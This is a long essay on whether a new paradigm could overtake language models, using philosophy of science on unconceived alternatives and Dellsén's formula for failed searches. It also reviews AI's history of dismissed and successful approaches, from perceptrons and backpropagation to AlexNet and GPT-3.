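A transformer that kept adjusting its parameters after release would be harder to classify. Its developers would probably call it the next version of their product. Sutton, who argues for systems that never stop learning, could reasonably call it the change he had asked for. Its success would count for the current paradigm if paradigms are defined by architecture, but not if they are defined by how systems learn.

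A language model trained mostly by reinforcement is an even harder case. In some of today's models, the later training stages already use more computing power than pretraining. Suppose reinforcement's share rises to 90%, then 99%, and finally 100%. At 100%, the system no longer learns by predicting human text, which is one of Genewein and colleagues' examples of a true shift and is close to what Silver and Sutton want. Yet no single step looks like a revolution. The share of computing power may also be the wrong measure, since pretraining that used only 1% of it could still supply most of what the system knows.

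Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes a scientific dispute with the same difficulty. Researchers on human origins were once bitterly divided over whether modern humans evolved in Africa and spread from there, or evolved in several regions and interbred with archaic populations. As genetic data accumulated, a spectrum of hypotheses about how much interbreeding took place, and where, replaced these two options. The original options could be defined to cover every possibility, but they were too coarse for a fair comparison. "Language models or something else" also covers every possibility, and it may be just as unhelpful.

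How broadly an approach is defined also affects how often an unconceived one seems to win. Nobody had published the transformer in 2016, so today's leading design was unconceived ten years ago if it counts as a separate approach. But it is also a neural network, and people have been building those since the 1950s. A historian who chose the definition afterwards could find almost any rate of wins by unconceived approaches in the same events.

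Forecasters can at least decide in advance what counts as a paradigm. One possible rule is that a system belongs to the current paradigm if it starts from a large neural network pretrained to predict mostly human-made data. Reasoning models and transformers with continual learning would then belong, but a system trained by reinforcement learning from the start would not. Other rules are just as defensible, and an investor may need a different one from a safety researcher.

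### When a failed search is evidence

Failing to find a rival can be informative once it is clear what counts as one. Dellsén works out how informative such a failure is in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*. The rivals in that paper are serious competing theories that the present evidence supports equally well, but the mathematics applies to a search for anything.

Let *p* be the probability, before we take the search into account, that no rival exists. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the search, which is the probability that people would have found a rival by now if one existed. There are two ways to end up with no known rival:

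- No rival exists. This has probability *p*, and the search is then certain to find nothing.
- A rival exists and everybody has missed it. This has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*).

The probability that no rival exists, given that nobody has found one, is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

Dividing the top and bottom by *p* gives Dellsén's formula:

1 / (1 + (1 − *s*)(1/*p* − 1))

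Dellsén's example starts from a pessimistic *p* of 0.2 and a good search, with *s* at 0.9. Then 1/*p* − 1 is 4, multiplying that by 1 − *s* gives 0.4, and the answer is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With a poor search, with *s* at 0.3, the answer is 1/3.8, or about 0.26, which is only slightly above the starting 0.2.

The same result is easier to see with 100 imaginary fields of research, of which 20 have no rival and 80 have one. A good search finds 72 of the 80 rivals. That leaves 28 fields without a known rival, and 20 of them really have none. A poor search finds only 24 rivals, which leaves 76 fields without a known rival, and the same 20 really have none.

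A good search can therefore justify confidence even from a pessimistic starting point, and Dellsén uses this against Stanford. When James Clerk Maxwell produced a rival to Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in a material medium, in 1855, Fresnel's theory was less than four decades old and few physicists were at work. The photon theory that physicists now accept dates from 1905, and the number of physicists has grown enormously since. The earlier failure to think of a rival to Fresnel's theory is therefore weak evidence that physicists are missing a rival to the photon theory today. Dellsén makes the same comparison between modern genetics, which has lasted for more than a century, and the theories of Darwin, Galton and Weismann, which came and went within about thirty years.

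Newton's mechanics is an awkward case for Dellsén because a fairly large community accepted it for a long time without thinking of relativity. Dellsén replies that high sensitivity is no guarantee and that such cases are rare.

### When the rival is a better design

If "rival" means a better AI design, the formula still holds, but its terms change their meaning.

A theory can be true, in which case no better account of the same facts exists, but machines seldom reach a comparable limit. It would be remarkable if a design from 2017, with later additions, were the best possible way to build an intelligent machine. If *p* is 0.01, then even after a search with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds no better design, the chance that none exists is only 9%. It is therefore more useful to ask whether any design could overtake the current paradigm on roughly the hardware and data that people have now, once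 somebody had the idea. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for this narrower question.

Rival AI designs are also harder to recognise than rival theories. Dellsén assumes that scientists can usually recognise a rival theory when they see it. In AI, somebody could publish the winning idea without anyone noticing, because its advantage appears only in a large and expensive training run. Sensitivity is then the chance that somebody formulated the design multiplied by the chance that somebody tested it well enough to recognise it. If the first is 0.9 and the second is one in three, the sensitivity is 0.3, and Dellsén's 0.71 falls to 0.26. Some of the designs missed in this way would be dismissed or neglected alternatives, already described in old conference papers.

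The biggest difference is in what a poor search implies. For Stanford, the worse scientists are at finding rivals, the less we should trust their theories. In AI, a poor search makes it more likely that a better design exists unseen but less likely that anybody will find it in time. To see how these effects combine, keep *p* at 0.2 and suppose that the field repeats its whole search with the same skill:

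| Sensitivity | Chance that a rival remains after the first search | Chance that the second search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% |

The best and worst searchers in this example differ greatly in skill but have almost the same chance of a surprise. That chance is highest for a field of intermediate skill. (A real second search would probably do worse than the one in this example, because the designs the first search missed are likely to be harder to find.) Evidence that AI researchers search badly is therefore not enough on its own to justify expecting a new paradigm soon.

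### How well the field searches

Dellsén names four indicators of sensitivity: how hard the domain is to think about, how open researchers are to alternatives, how large and skilled the research community is, and how much time it has had. Dellsén gives no rule for combining them and uses them only to compare one case with another.

In one respect, AI is easier to explore than most of science, since a researcher can often program and test a new learning rule within days. But small trials mislead when a method works well only at scale. People also have poor intuitions about what a network with billions of parameters will learn, and Dellsén expects rival theories to remain unconceived longest in domains that are alien to everyday thinking.

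The current paradigm is young. Transformers are nine years old, about a quarter of the age of Fresnel's theory when Maxwell proposed his rival theory. But the paradigm's age understates the effort put into it. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and spending on computing hardware has grown about two and a half times a year.

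The field's size is the best reason to think it searches well. AI has far more researchers and money than the study of heredity had in Darwin's day, and AI systems have begun to help with the search. Genewein and colleagues note that a laboratory could run twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, while training people takes years. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, has already found new algorithms.

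It is less clear that artificial researchers would search in new places. Genewein and colleagues discuss their co-author Alexander Lerchner's "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, that systems trained on human ideas can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, a million artificial researchers might search the same places as the humans they learned from, only much faster. The recent proofs of famous open problems count somewhat against it, although a proof can be new without requiring new basic concepts.

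The number of researchers also doesn't show what they are looking for. Genewein and colleagues describe a community working frantically to add missing ingredients to the current paradigm, and they expect true paradigm shifts to come mostly after such additions stop helping. If so, researchers will look hardest for alternatives only once they need them, and their failure to find one while the current paradigm is still succeeding is weak evidence that none exists.

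Dellsén cites a 2002 survey in which about 90% of scientists agreed that scientists should consider ideas that contradict their own work, though it is easy to agree with that in a survey. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) argues that the incentives for such openness have worsened. Before the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists lived on private means and could pursue any idea they liked. Professional scientists depend on their colleagues' good opinion, and since the Second World War they have also had to persuade a panel of established researchers before starting a project. In Big Science, where large teams share expensive equipment, junior researchers mostly carry out a senior researcher's programme.

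Stanford reports that researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive research awards from America's National Institutes of Health in 1980, but less than 17% in 2003. In an experiment from 2000, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong. Good communication, which Godfrey-Smith had counted among the strengths of modern science, may also do harm. In Kevin Zollman's models of idealised scientific communities, freer communication leads researchers to agree sooner but makes them more likely to settle on an inferior view.

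AI fits part of this picture. Few organisations can pay for the largest training runs, and a junior researcher can't divert one to test a hunch. Results spread within days through preprints and shared code, and Zollman's communities agree too early under these conditions. But private money makes AI less like the sciences Stanford describes. One of Stanford's remedies is to support exceptional people rather than particular projects, as aristocratic patrons once did, and the billion dollars that investors reportedly gave LeCun's AMI Labs looks much like patronage. Stanford also admits it is hard to weigh these pressures against the advantages of a larger and better-connected community.

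Computer chips also influence which AI designs succeed. Hooker (2020) uses the name *The Hardware Lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) recounts how deep learning benefited from this lottery when researchers began to run it on graphics chips. Hooker warns that more specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. *Beyond Moore's Law* suggests that chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion, which starts from noise and refines a whole passage in several steps, whereas a standard language model writes one token after another.

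Researchers have some influence over the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also create a market for those chips. But it adds, following Kuhn, that the dominant paradigm shapes the development of new tools. The chips therefore partly reflect what researchers already believed.

Researchers are more likely to overlook or misjudge a new design if it is poorly suited to existing chips, which lowers the sensitivity of the search. Even if somebody recognises its value, the design has to wait for suitable hardware while the current paradigm keeps improving.

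This suggests that sensitivity differs greatly between kinds of rival. Thousands of people have the means and motive to find designs that resemble a transformer and run well on the same chips, so a sensitivity of 0.9 may be about right for those. For a design that needs new hardware, or that shows no advantage until someone trains it at great expense, 0.3 could be too high. Both numbers are guesses, but there is better reason to think sensitivity is higher for the first kind than to trust either number.

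### The cathedral problem

Ruhmkorff thinks scientists might one day have good evidence that no serious rivals remain. Their theories would have to stay stable for a very long time despite vigorous attempts to replace them, theories from different fields would have to fit together, and institutions would have to support unpopular ideas. But this evidence may come generations after scientists first accept the theories. Ruhmkorff calls this the cathedral problem, after Karl Popper's comparison of scientists to masons adding to a cathedral.

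Philosophers disagree about what the masons should believe in the meantime. Evidentialists think the masons should believe nothing beyond their present evidence, while voluntarists think some may reasonably be more optimistic than others. Ruhmkorff tentatively prefers voluntarism. Scientists who believe in a theory may work on it with more energy. It is also very hard to tell which theories Stanford's argument covers, so a duty to suspend belief in those theories would be hard to follow.

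AI engineers need this permission less. They can work hard on transformers without believing that no better design will replace them, because their aim is to build a machine that works. The permission doesn't help forecasters either, because their job is to give other people a probability that reflects the evidence.

AI researchers are also more likely than Ruhmkorff's masons to see how things turn out. A system may reach transformative capability within years, and people will then know roughly how it works. They may never know whether a better design was possible. But funders and governments have to make many of their decisions before they can know either of these things.

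### The brain as evidence

Stanford cannot identify any of the unconceived theories he thinks exist, but Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like systems to overtake language models, can at least cite the brain as an existing example of the kind of system he has in mind.

Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is present in the human cortex (the brain's outer layer) but missing from language models. On this view, the cortex is a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The brain's design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body. Yet that design, unchanged, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes says a language model trained without any grammatical text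 would never do so.

Byrnes infers that the right algorithm could learn to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. In 2025 he guessed that this approach was probably 5 to 25 years away.

The brain shows that general ability is possible with far less text than a language model reads. No case from the history of science gives Stanford such direct evidence that an alternative exists. But the brain is much weaker evidence for Byrnes's hardware estimate, which depends on a contested view of what the brain computes. Nerve cells also work very differently from graphics chips, and a method that is efficient on one may be inefficient on the other.

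One reply is that if such a powerful approach existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes associates this reply with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, many years after they became possible, but lists wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions.

Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes argued that an idea can be simple even if it takes a long time to find, since many proofs look elegant once found.

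Some of Byrnes's opponents expect language models to discover the next paradigm themselves, while Byrnes expected them to remain research aids comparable to programming software. He now seems to have greatly underestimated them. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs.

The reply that somebody would already have found a usable algorithm if one existed assumes what Dellsén calls high sensitivity, which is doubtful for the cortex. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do, and Byrnes knows of no simulation based on them that has a practical use today. Because the problem is so hard, decades of failure are only weak evidence that no usable algorithm exists, but the difficulty is also a reason to doubt that anybody will find one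 soon.

A stronger reply from other critics is that people would see the new approach coming. An early, weaker version would appear first, and developers would combine it with language models, so it would add to existing progress instead of suddenly replacing it. Some add that natural selection keeps changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that each helped when they arose.

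Byrnes answers that until a brain-like system was nearly finished, it would do nothing impressive that language models can't do, and that superintelligence would then take perhaps 30 person-years of work or less. The argument from evolution also has a gap, because a design that developed gradually may still not work when only partly copied. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

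This answer shows that a sudden arrival is possible, but not that it is likely. A partial discovery that improved language models even slightly would be worth a lot of money, and many people would try to use it. For Byrnes to be right, every partial version would have to be useless for improving language models. If even one helped, the first transformative system might be a language model with some of the brain's methods built in, and people would disagree about whether it belonged to a new paradigm.

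## What AI researchers dismissed and what then succeeded

AI researchers have also rejected approaches that later succeeded, and this record bears on the question more directly than the history of heredity research does. Neural networks are the best-documented case. Most experts gave up on them around 1970, and many did so again in the 1990s, but all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

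### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which learned to classify simple images. Bottou stresses in *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015) that it was a machine, not an algorithm. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), a version called Mark 1 had a "retina" of 400 input units, 512 association units that each received signals from some of the input units, and 8 output units.

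The wiring from the retina to the association units was fixed, but each connection from an association unit to an output unit had an adjustable weight. An output unit added up its weighted signals and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. A simple rule changed the weights after each wrong answer. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights gave the right answer for every training example, the rule would find such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

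For some jobs no such setting exists. The smallest example is a unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1. The unit fires if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical function "and". Now suppose it should fire when exactly one input is on. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR, and it makes four demands:

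- With both inputs off, the unit must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first input on, it must fire, so *w*₁ is greater than *t*.
- With only the second input on, it must fire, so *w*₂ is greater than *t*.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is at most *t*.

The second and third demands make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so the sum is also greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth demand, so no amount of training can satisfy all four.

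One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. With weights of 1 on the direct connections and an output threshold of 0.5, the output fires when one input is on (a total of 1) but not when both are (1 + 1 − 2 = 0). Researchers knew in the early 1960s that hidden units would help, but they did not know how to train them, because they had no good way to work out how much a weight deep inside the network had contributed to a mistake.

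In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went well beyond XOR. They studied networks with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit takes input from only a small part of the retina, because a unit connected to all of it could compute the answer by itself. One task was parity, or whether the number of active points is odd or even, and XOR is its two-point version. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from the entire retina.

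Minsky and Papert proved a similar result about detecting whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Their proof uses a long figure whose ends are so far apart that no association unit receives input from both. The figure starts in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both ends leaves two pieces again. The perceptron adds up the signals from the left end, the right end and the middle, and it must output "connected" when exactly one end has changed. This is XOR on a larger scale, and no set of weights can compute it.

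Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program does both tasks easily. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception.

### From a theorem to a verdict

These theorems are correct, but they don't apply to networks with several layers of adjustable weights. For those networks, Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem.

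Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that neural network research was in trouble by the mid-1960s. The book came out later, although what MIT News calls computer science lore says it killed the field. The three main American groups had all tried to train deeper networks and failed to find an adequate method. Bernard Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network machine in 1966 and turned to a mobile robot that planned with symbols. Rosenblatt carried on, but could not persuade ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to pay for a large project. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

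Rosenblatt had been open about the difficulties. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train deeper networks and how to separate a figure from its background.

Olazaran's main finding is that AI researchers came to treat the proven limits of single-layer networks as limits of neural networks in general, although the mathematics did not justify this. By then symbolic AI had ARPA funding and privileged access to digital computers, and few people who could have answered Minsky and Papert were still working on networks. In a later article, Olazaran calls this reading the official interpretation of the debate and attributes it to symbolic AI's rise and need for legitimacy.

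Olazaran, a sociologist, holds that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and cannot explain why it ended that way. The history doesn't depend on that view. Several able groups had failed for years to train deeper networks, which was real evidence against the approach, though much weaker than a proof.

The verdict then became evidence for symbolic AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, defended the hypothesis that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. Part of their case was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses". This is the inference by elimination that Stanford distrusts. In Dellsén's terms, they were relying on a search with low sensitivity, since hardly anybody was still funding research in the area where the rival turned out to be.

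### Backpropagation and a second decline

Most researchers learned how to train deeper networks in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually made no difference and occasionally reversed the answer. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth curve, which let them use calculus to work out how much each weight contributes to the final error, even several layers back. Their procedure starts from the error at the output, works backwards through the layers, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Others had found the basic idea earlier, including Paul Werbos in a 1974 thesis.

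The procedure can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely mattered in practice, and said they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge.

In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert described backpropagation as merely one way of computing a gradient and warned that such methods deteriorate on larger problems. They cited a network that needed 45,200 training trials to learn parity for just four inputs, and doubted that anyone could call this good or bad without knowing why it took so many.

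Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, was more conciliatory about the original book. He admitted to "some hostility" behind it and to a worry that networks were wasting research money, but also wrote that readers had taken it to prove much more than it did. He pointed out that more than half of it concerns things that perceptrons *can* do. He blamed AI researchers' habit of judging a mechanism good or bad in general instead of asking which tasks it suited.

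The revival produced some impressive results. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, reached 95% accuracy in training and 78% on a passage it had not seen. By the mid-1990s, banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques. But LeCun and others had much less success with larger and more complex images, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

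Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. Their mathematics was more elegant, and their training could not get stuck as backpropagation could. *The big deal about neural networks* (Cook, 2016) quotes an account that calls neural networks of this period "passé". Timothy Lee, who wrote the *Understanding AI* article, took an AI course at Princeton in 2008 and got the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

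### ImageNet in 2012

While Lee was taking that course, Fei-Fei Li's team in the same building was assembling ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. Li was building it because she thought computer vision needed far more data, not to help neural networks. A mentor told her she had taken the idea much too far. From 2010 her team ran a yearly contest on a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won the first two years, and the second winner barely improved on the first, so Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

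In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Each program could name five categories for an image, and an error was counted if the right one was not among them. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit this result with the rapid adoption of deep learning in computer vision. They are not neutral, but the speed of the change is undisputed. Google bought the winners' company within months for $44 million.

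AlexNet closely resembled the networks LeCun had built in the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, using software that Nvidia had released in 2006 to little interest. Li recalled that most of her colleagues had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

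This reversal was much faster than the one in the 1980s, probably because the contest gave everyone the same images and the same measure of success. Computer vision researchers could hardly defend a method with a 26% error rate against one with 15%, whereas Minsky and Papert had been able to argue about whether 45,200 trials was a good result.

### Language models from 2018 to 2020

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and Google pretrained transformers on large amounts of text, then adapted them to particular tasks. Specialists in language processing adopted this approach quickly because it beat their existing methods. They were less sure about OpenAI's bolder idea of making the model larger and skipping the adaptation.

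OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters. If a user typed "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for a summary) after an article, the model would attempt to summarize it. Its developers described such abilities, which it had not been specifically trained for, as far from usable in practice. When OpenAI delayed releasing the full model for fear of misuse, many researchers accused the company of hype.

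GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters. Its developers had not set out to teach it arithmetic, but after a few worked examples in its prompt, it added two-digit numbers without error in their tests and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time. The paper describing it won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But its developers warned that larger models of this kind might run into the limits of training on text prediction.

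Others doubted that the approach led anywhere near general intelligence. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. LeCun, whose own approach experts had once dismissed, compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the Moon. Some specialists doubted that GPT-3 was even a proper object of study. Yuxi Liu, who studies how neural networks scale, quotes Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, as saying that what GPT-3 can or can't continue is "not actually even a machine learning research question".

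### Dismissed or unconceived?

The position of each winning idea depends on the date from which one looks:

| Idea that later succeeded | Earlier date | Position at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks with several trainable layers | 1970 | Dismissed: several groups had tried and most experts expected nothing |
| Backpropagation as the way to train them | 1960 | Largely unconceived in AI, though control engineers were developing related methods |
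| Large neural networks for vision | 2008 | Dismissed by most, pursued by a few such as Hinton and LeCun |
| The transformer | 2010 | Unconceived |
| Very large language models as a route to general ability | 2019 | Pursued by OpenAI, doubted by many specialists |

Few experts in 2010 would have expected a program that learned to continue text to also write working software. By 2019 people could at least argue about this idea, but from the standpoint of 2010 it looks like the best candidate for a whole approach that nobody had conceived.

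But parts of the idea are old. In 1948 Claude Shannon used the statistics of words to generate imitation English. Jeffrey Elman trained a small network in 1990 to predict the next word in simple sentences, and found that it had learned to distinguish nouns from verbs without being told about either. Matt Mahoney argued in 1999 that predicting text as well as people do would require human-level intelligence, so text compression, which depends on prediction, could serve as a test for AI. In 2006 Marcus Hutter offered a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, for similar reasons. Sutskever, James Martens and Hinton mentioned this connection as a speculation in a 2011 paper on a network that predicted text one character at a time.

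So someone had already described the task, the kind of network, and the link to general intelligence. It is much harder to find anyone before 2018 who predicted that a network of affordable size would learn translation, arithmetic and programming while its predictions were still far from perfect. Mahoney's argument concerned a program that already predicted as well as a person. It didn't address whether a real network would approach that level or stall after learning grammar.

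Next-word prediction was therefore not strictly unconceived. Engineers were already using it to improve speech recognition and machine translation, but they mostly failed to foresee how much else it could do. Rowbottom makes a similar point about Newton's mechanics.

However, a forecaster would have had to recognise this precursor in advance, which is harder than finding it afterwards. Someone listing routes to general AI in 2010 would probably have included brain simulation, logic and reinforcement learning, but not text prediction. A few people had discussed text prediction in papers on compression, but to that forecaster it was not much more useful than an idea nobody had thought of.

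The clearest unconceived alternatives in this record are components, such as backpropagation and the transformer. The broad approaches that succeeded had all been formulated at least ten years earlier. But the record contains only a few changes of approach, and this pattern depends on how broadly one defines an approach.

### Too much faith in the leading approach

Experts have also expected progress too soon. In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon proposed the summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

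Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what people knew in 1955. Its organisers had as much expertise as anyone at the time. They broke the problem down sensibly, knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, and had a record of turning complicated problems into working models. Computers already did calculations that had once required highly skilled people, so it was natural to expect that they would soon handle ordinary language. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, yet was wildly wrong. They blame informal concepts, which people understand so easily that they overlook how much a machine would have to know.

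Simon made bolder predictions. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was also extrapolating from success, since he had written a program with Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw that proved dozens of theorems in logic.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He described a cycle of early success and grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he expected it to continue. He also argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people rely on context and on unconscious processes that symbolic programs lacked.

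Armstrong and colleagues find these criticisms remarkably good and often made for the right reasons, even though Dreyfus was an outsider whom AI researchers had sensible grounds to ignore. But Dreyfus also overreached when he suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that progress would need non-digital machines. Neural networks running on digital computers later overcame many of the difficulties he had identified.

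The cycle repeated in the 1980s with expert systems. The best known, XCON, worked out which components each customer's order needed at Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But specialists had to write and maintain thousands of rules by hand, and such systems often failed when a case fell outside their rules. The market for the specialised computers that many expert systems ran on collapsed in 1987.

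Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made a still larger bet in 1982, when it began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build parallel computers for logical inference. The computers were meant to support conversation and translation. The engineers built working machines, but the project fell well short of those aims, and ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the special ones. Olazaran noted in 1991 that people expected Japan's next national computing programme to include neural networks.

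ARPA and many researchers were so confident in symbolic AI that they saw little reason to support a rival approach. Anyone in 1985 who assumed that the leading approach would be the first to reach general ability would have backed expert systems. But distrusting the leading approach would have been a mistake in computer vision after 2012, when deep learning continued to outperform other approaches year after year.

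### The dismissals that nobody remembers

People remember that experts were wrong about neural networks because neural networks succeeded. They have mostly forgotten the approaches that experts rejected and that never came to much. Some examples from AI and computing are:

- Analog computers, which represent numbers by continuous voltages. Most customers had abandoned them for digital machines by about 1965. Some researchers now want to revive analog hardware for AI, but it has not yet displaced digital chips.
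- Programs that evolve by random changes to their own instructions. Richard Friedberg tried this at IBM in the late 1950s, and it did worse than pure chance. Later versions found some uses but never led the field.
- Common sense written out by hand. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began in 1984 and collected millions of facts and rules, and it never produced the general intelligence Lenat hoped for.
- Hierarchical temporal memory, a learning method that Jeff Hawkins based on the cortex in the 2000s. Most machine learning researchers ignored it, and it has not matched ordinary neural networks on standard tests.

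Rosenblatt, who was right about perceptrons, also spent part of the 1960s on experiments in memory transfer. Other scientists attempted it by injecting untrained animals with extracts from the brains of trained ones. The research died out, and few people now cite it as a lesson about dismissing unorthodox ideas. Funders see more of the failures. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research during Rosenblatt's time, told Olazaran he had often heard researchers say they would have succeeded with another year and another million dollars.

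A list of famous wrong dismissals leaves out the dismissed approaches that never succeeded, so it cannot show how often dismissals are wrong. Suppose experts dismiss 200 approaches and 4 later succeed. A historian who records only those 4 will have a list on which the experts were wrong every time, although their error rate was 2%.

Being right 98% of the time does not mean that winners seldom come from the dismissed group. Suppose that experts also favour 10 approaches and that 4 of these succeed. Each favoured approach then had a 40% chance and each dismissed one only 2%, but half of the eight winners are approaches that experts had dismissed. Someone choosing a single project should follow the experts, while someone estimating where the next winner will come from has to take the whole dismissed group seriously. (The figures are invented, and nobody has compiled the real ones.)

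Lists of surprises also omit successes that were widely expected. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with a faster and more refined version of the search that chess programmers had used for decades. This success for the leading approach seldom appears in arguments about how paradigms change.

The count also changes with time. In 1980 a fair-minded historian would have listed neural networks among the approaches that experts had rightly rejected. Some entries on the list above could also be reclassified, so any error rate calculated today is provisional.

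### The computers of the time

One defense of the experts is that neural networks did not work on the computers they had. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless in the 1960s even with more money, because the means to build it did not exist. *Understanding AI* similarly argues that LeCun could not have trained a network as large as AlexNet in the 1990s, because no chip was powerful enough and nobody had collected enough images. A reader of the article commented that the conventional wisdom had been right, since none of the components worked until somebody combined them.

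This defence is strong for the 1990s and 2000s but weaker for the years before 1986. The network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to compute XOR had a handful of weights and was shown 2,232 examples. Training it took perhaps a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations, which a large computer of the mid-1960s could do in seconds. NETtalk had about 18,000 connections and trained for roughly twelve hours on a VAX, a minicomputer no faster than the best supercomputer of 1964. Training it on that supercomputer would have been extravagant but possible. Before 1986 the main obstacle to a convincing demonstration was that few people in AI knew about backpropagation.

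In his own defence, Minsky told Olazaran that an efficient method in the 1960s meant one that learned in a few thousand trials, whereas by the late 1980s a million was acceptable. That was a good reason for a researcher in 1969 to work on something else, but it doesn't support a prediction that deeper networks would be sterile, because computers were already improving quickly and the standard was bound to change with them.

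Some people did reason about future machines. In 1988 Craig Fields of DARPA said the agency was starting a programme on neural networks in the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance". He admitted that theory could not support this and called the programme a gamble. DARPA's own study had suggested $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

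Fields's bet eventually succeeded, but a researcher who took it up in 1988 would have waited 24 years for AlexNet. Choosing support vector machines in 2000 was reasonable because they worked better than neural networks with the computers and data available then. A forecaster looking twenty years ahead needed to know which method would improve most with a thousand times more computing power and data.

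## How doubts about language models have fared

Critics of language models have made two kinds of claim, which people often confuse. The first is about ability, such as the claim that a system trained on text cannot plan. Anyone can test this by giving the system a planning problem. The second is that language models will not lead to human-level AI. That question can stay open however well the models plan, until some system reaches human level.

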